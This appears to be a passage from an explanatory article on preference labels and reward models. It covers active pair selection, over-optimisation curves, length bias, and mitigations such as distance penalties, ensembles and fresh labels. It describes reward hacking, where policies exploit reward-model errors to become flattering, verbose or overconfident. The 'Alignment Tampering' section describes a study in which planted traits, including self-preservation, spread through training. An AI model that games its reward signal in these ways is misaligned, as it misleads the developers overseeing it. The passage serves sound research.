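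These conditions were favourable because the team built a known bias into each judge, such as a preference for longer summaries, and took the "human" labels for summaries and dialogue from Claude Haiku 5.5. A real judge may have several smaller biases, and real raters disagree with each other. The same subtraction would work in a reward model's Bradley-Terry loss, but the experiments did not test this.

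### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer with a fixed budget can also try to buy more informative labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt. A group of small networks predicted a score for every response, and the spread of their predictions measured uncertainty. The system then chose two responses for a judge to compare and retrained the networks on the result before moving to the next batch of prompts.

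The team's best methods are designed to pick pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. One of them, DeltaUCB, picks the pair in which one response could most plausibly be far better than the other, given the uncertainty. The table shows each method's improvement over the starting model, in percentage points, when choosing pairs for the UltraFeedback prompts.

| How the pairs were chosen | Reward model on RewardBench 2 | Policy, average of four tests |
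|---|---|---|
| At random | +27.8 | +4.6 |
| Two responses likely to be the best (DTS) | +22.4 | +2.3 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +33.9 | +12.0 |
| A large Qwen model's response over a small one's, with no judge | +10.0 | +13.7 |

Comparing two strong responses was worse than choosing at random, apparently because the differences were too small to learn from. Always preferring the large Qwen model's responses produced a good policy but a poor reward model, which was trained on responses from only two sources.

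The savings were also much smaller for reward models. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs beat those trained on 60,000 random ones, but a reward model needed about 40,000 to match training on the full dataset without active selection. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than large gaps for reward models, which would explain why random selection did fairly well.

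The method reduces the number of labels needed but not the amount of computation, since 30 models have to answer every prompt. It also relies on the judge, whose biases affect both the labels and the predictions that guide later choices. On the prompts from Skywork's 80,000-pair collection, the original, carefully selected pairs produced a better reward model than any of the automatic methods.

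## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

A small bias in the labels can cause a large change in a policy's behaviour. Among many candidate responses, the one with the highest score is likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Training on the scores then moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the labelled data, and the reward model is less reliable on such responses. If training continues after true quality stops rising, the score keeps going up while the responses get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

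### How selection magnifies errors

Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A developer draws 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, its score is 2.50 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its quality is only 1.25 above, and error accounts for the other half of the apparent gain.

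Quality still rises in this example. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that errors of this kind slow the improvement but never reverse it. They attribute declines in quality mostly to errors that get worse as responses become more unusual. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep raising the score when answers are already far too long.

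In one example, a small reward model chose among sampled answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It picked "A sponge" from 10 samples and a muddled answer about a tornado from 100. The small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the score from a much larger reward model fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, though, and the choice from 30,000 samples scored well with both models.

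Reinforcement learning can magnify a bias much further than best-of-n sampling, which can make a response at most n times as likely as before. If training reaches its optimum under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, it multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score / w), where w is the penalty's weight, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose raters choose a response with a flattering opening 55% of the time when the two responses are otherwise equally good. The Bradley-Terry loss turns this into a score gap of 0.20. If w is 0.04, training multiplies the odds of a flattering opening by e⁵, or about 148. A policy that opened 10% of its responses with flattery would end up doing so in 94%. Real training usually stops short of this theoretical optimum, but a preference of five percentage points in the labels can still make flattery much more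 common.

### Distance from the starting model

Researchers measure how far training has moved a policy by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. They sample responses from the new policy, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, and average the results. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical.

For best-of-n sampling, the distance depends only on n:

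distance = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The very best responses become n times as likely, which gives the ln n term. The selected response is usually a little below the very best, and averaging over where it falls subtracts (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, the distance is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84. The distance grows slowly, to about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000.

### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured over-optimisation in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set 10% aside for testing and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against these smaller models and tracked how the large model scored the results.

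With d as the square root of the distance, two formulas fitted the change in true quality:

best-of-n: quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: quality = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and falls back to the starting quality at d = α/β. The team chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

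The table applies the best-of-n formula to two imaginary reward models, both with α = 1.

| Samples (n) | Distance | Quality gain, β = 0.25 | Quality gain, β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 0.94 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples. A modest decrease in β moves the peak from about 150 samples to 1,400.

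Larger reward models had a lower β in the experiments, so quality peaked later and higher. More training data also raised quality and reduced over-optimisation, but the effect did not fit a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did.

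Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, though the larger one gained less because it started out better. Reinforcement learning had to move the policy much further than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so the distance at which one method peaks is little help in predicting where the other will.

These curves don't account for label bias. The same large reward model supplied the labels and measured quality, so every label was correct by definition. If the labels come from hurried raters or forum votes, quality as judged by a careful reader could peak earlier than quality as measured by the same kind of label.

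### Tests on newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how peak quality depends on the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Peak quality rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises peak quality about 12% less than going from 1,000 to 10,000, though it takes ten times as many new labels.

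They also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where the quality of responses follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

In this formula, σ is the spread of quality, K is the distance, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise the limit and mainly gives the policy more room to exploit errors. A developer should therefore let the distance grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

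The trend held when the team added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. This noise was random and mostly affected close pairs, so the result is not evidence about labels with a consistent bias. The team also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies for creative writing using cheap labels. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, labelled by votes, and used that model's verdicts as the standard of quality. Smaller judges were trained on those verdicts, then picked the better story in each new pair as the policy wrote them. Some judges reasoned before answering, while others gave only a verdict.

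The reasoning judges matched the standard better on human-written stories, but training with the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Training with a judge that was 79.2% accurate also produced a better policy than training with a later, 82.3% accurate version. This adds to the evidence that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to results after training.

Over-optimisation was clear in some runs. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge had reached 542. With a reasoning judge, larger policies peaked sooner, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The largest peaked after about 130 training steps, while the two smallest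 were still close to their best after 460.

The advantage of verdict-only judges is less certain than the declines, because the standard was also a verdict-only Qwen3 model and may be biased towards policies trained by similar judges. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the verdict-only side 42 times, which could easily be chance. The stories also lost variety despite their high ratings. In one verdict-only run, 94% of the stories from the best version of the policy had the same opening line.

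Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits this kind of training, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

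### How much of the gain was added length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from preference training was due to longer text. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of label: human choices between answers in WebGPT, upvotes on Stack Exchange, and pairs from RLCD, where a language model wrote the worse response after being told to be unhelpful.

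To separate the effect of length from other causes of a higher score, one study sorted responses into groups of similar length and compared each group's average score before and after training. Any gain within a group can't come from added length. The rest of the gain comes from the policy writing longer responses.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is labelled better | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
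| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to added length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate over the starting policy | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when trained on a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

WebGPT shows most clearly how a small bias in the labels can grow. The longer answer was preferred in only 55.7% of pairs, yet almost all of the reward gain came from length. This is partly because most pairs were hard to learn from, and the pairs that the reward model learned with confidence tended to be ones where the longer answer was better. Length accounted for a smaller share of the gain on Stack Exchange, perhaps partly because the starting policy's responses were already close to the length limit.

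The last row comes from a reward that ignored content and favoured responses close to a longer target length. It did as well as the learned reward models in comparisons by AI judges, which may themselves favour length. But length alone doesn't explain those wins. Choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting policy won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though the chosen responses were longer than those of the policy trained on the length-only reward.

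Reward models still have a length bias, but it no longer always favours long responses. *One Bias After Another* found a significant length-related bias in all five reward models it tested, including some with the highest benchmark scores. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), every model tested preferred the longer of two short descriptions of a scenario, and each extra token raised a description's odds of being preferred by 7% to 15%. Adjusting for length barely changed the models' accuracy, so a model can have a length bias without getting a lower benchmark score.

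### Alignment Tampering

Labels can also reward a trait that no annotator wants. Usually, the policy writes the responses that annotators compare. If its better responses happen to share an unrelated trait, annotators will keep choosing responses with that trait, and the labels don't show why they chose them.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a helpful response that repeatedly mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not, with equal probability. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

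In 41.2% of the pairs, only the chosen response mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its labels learned the opposite preference and scored the version with the word higher in 76.9% of such pairs.

To check that people would label the responses the same way, the team recruited 20 participants through Prolific, a site for finding survey volunteers and paid annotators. Each participant read 50 prompts, with four responses per prompt, and picked the best and worst response to each. The team removed seven faulty answers. In 36.1% of the remaining 993, only the best response mentioned AI, and in 1.3% only the worst did.

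Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation each then raised the share of responses mentioning AI from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it to 60%. Best-of-n sampling also amplified nine other traits built into policies in the same way, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a desire for self-preservation.

Best-of-16 sampling did not make the word more common when responses with and without it were about equally good, but when those with it were only slightly better, their share rose from 11% to 33%. Using four independent reward models that penalized the word did not stop it from spreading, because the responses that contained it really were better.

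The tampering did not require the policy to be aware that it was in training, though the word suggests intent. The test was also artificial, because the team created the poor responses by prompting a language model to order users to do harmful things, which gave annotators an easy choice. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such a strong link between quality and an unwanted trait. A weaker link is plausible, since a model's most careful answers may also be its longest or most confident.

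### Distance penalties and early stopping

A distance penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. In the earlier example, raising the share of flattering openings from 10% to 94% moves the policy a distance of just under 2, about the same as best-of-16 sampling. A policy can therefore develop a bad habit, such as the constant farewells of Meta's chatbot, without moving far.

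In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty affected true quality in the same way as stopping training early. Policies at the same distance from the starting model were equally good whether or not they had trained with a penalty, though the team warns that this may depend on the training settings. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the average response on WebGPT fell from 230 tokens to 120, but AI judges preferred the new policy's responses to the ordinary policy's only 45% of the time. On RLCD, responses got no shorter.

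Some penalty still seems to help keep the text sensible. When Singhal and colleagues removed it from training on the length-only reward, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%, even though the responses were much longer. They suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy adds more description instead.

Early stopping works only if the developer can tell when quality has peaked. The reward score doesn't show this, so the developer needs human evaluation or a judge that doesn't share the reward model's biases. The stopping point from one run also may not suit the next, since quality peaked at different points in Raychev and colleagues' experiments. In *Alignment Tampering*, quality and the unwanted trait rose together, so a developer watching quality alone would have had no reason to stop.

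### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several reward models, for instance by averaging their scores or using the lowest. If the models make different mistakes and one scores a response too highly, the others probably will not. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation.

Reward models trained on the same labels share the bias in those labels, so averaging them can't remove it. Hahm and colleagues tested a related method called WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models to make a single one. The share of responses mentioning AI still rose to 100%, and it rose faster than with the two other specialised reward models they tried, which held it to 59% and 67%. But the policies trained with those two improved much less, with win rates of 64% and 70% over the starting policy, compared with more than 90% for WARM.

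### Fresh labels on new responses

Collecting labels on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model directly addresses the problem of unfamiliar responses. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, true quality ends up β × d × ln k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from four to eight. They did not test this prediction, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that gains shrink with each round.

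New labels from the same source have the same biases, and even unbiased annotators may not help much once most responses share a trait. Hahm and colleagues added labels for 2,560 new prompts in each of five rounds. By the second round, nearly every new response mentioned AI, so most new pairs had the word in both responses and the reward model could learn nothing about it from them. The word's spread slowed substantially only in the fifth round, when the policy's quality also improved more slowly.

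### Separate rewards for separate aims

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each aim, such as helpfulness and safety, and add up the weighted scores. The developer can then adjust one aim without relabelling the data for the others. But a bad choice of weights can undo the benefit, as it did with Meta's heart reactions and perhaps with OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

The simplest version adds a length penalty to an ordinary reward, but this can create a different problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a leading Skywork reward model and penalties of different sizes. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their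 original levels.

One likely reason is that shorter answers leave less room for expressions of doubt, which reward models already tend to penalise. *One Bias After Another* found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change in the length experiment, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the damage.

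*Reward Bias Substitution* also reviews 30 published methods for reducing reward model biases, and finds that none was published with enough evidence to rule out this kind of side effect. It recommends trying each method in best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

Removing a bias from inside the reward model may do less damage. *One Bias After Another* compares the model's internal vectors for wordy and concise correct answers, finds the direction in which they differ and removes it. In best-of-64 sampling on school mathematics, this nearly eliminated the link between length and score and raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach failed for sycophancy because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right.

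### The case for moderate optimisation

Defenders of reward models trained on cheap labels can reply that a flawed reward often still improves the policy if training doesn't go too far. Gao and colleagues' curves support this, since true quality rises before it falls. In experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues, policies also improved even with reward models less accurate than the alternatives.

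Developers can also limit training too much. Raychev and colleagues compared five weights for the penalty on moving away from the starting model. The weakest penalty produced the best stories by their standard, with a peak rating of 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest. The policies held close to their starting point therefore missed most of the available gain.

Reducing a bias can improve the result further, even with labels from the same source. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack Exchange pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then trained a new policy. Its responses averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy, and AI judges preferred them 57% of the time. The same method failed on WebGPT, where the reward model learned almost nothing about answer quality once length was balanced and was right on only 52.6% of pairs.
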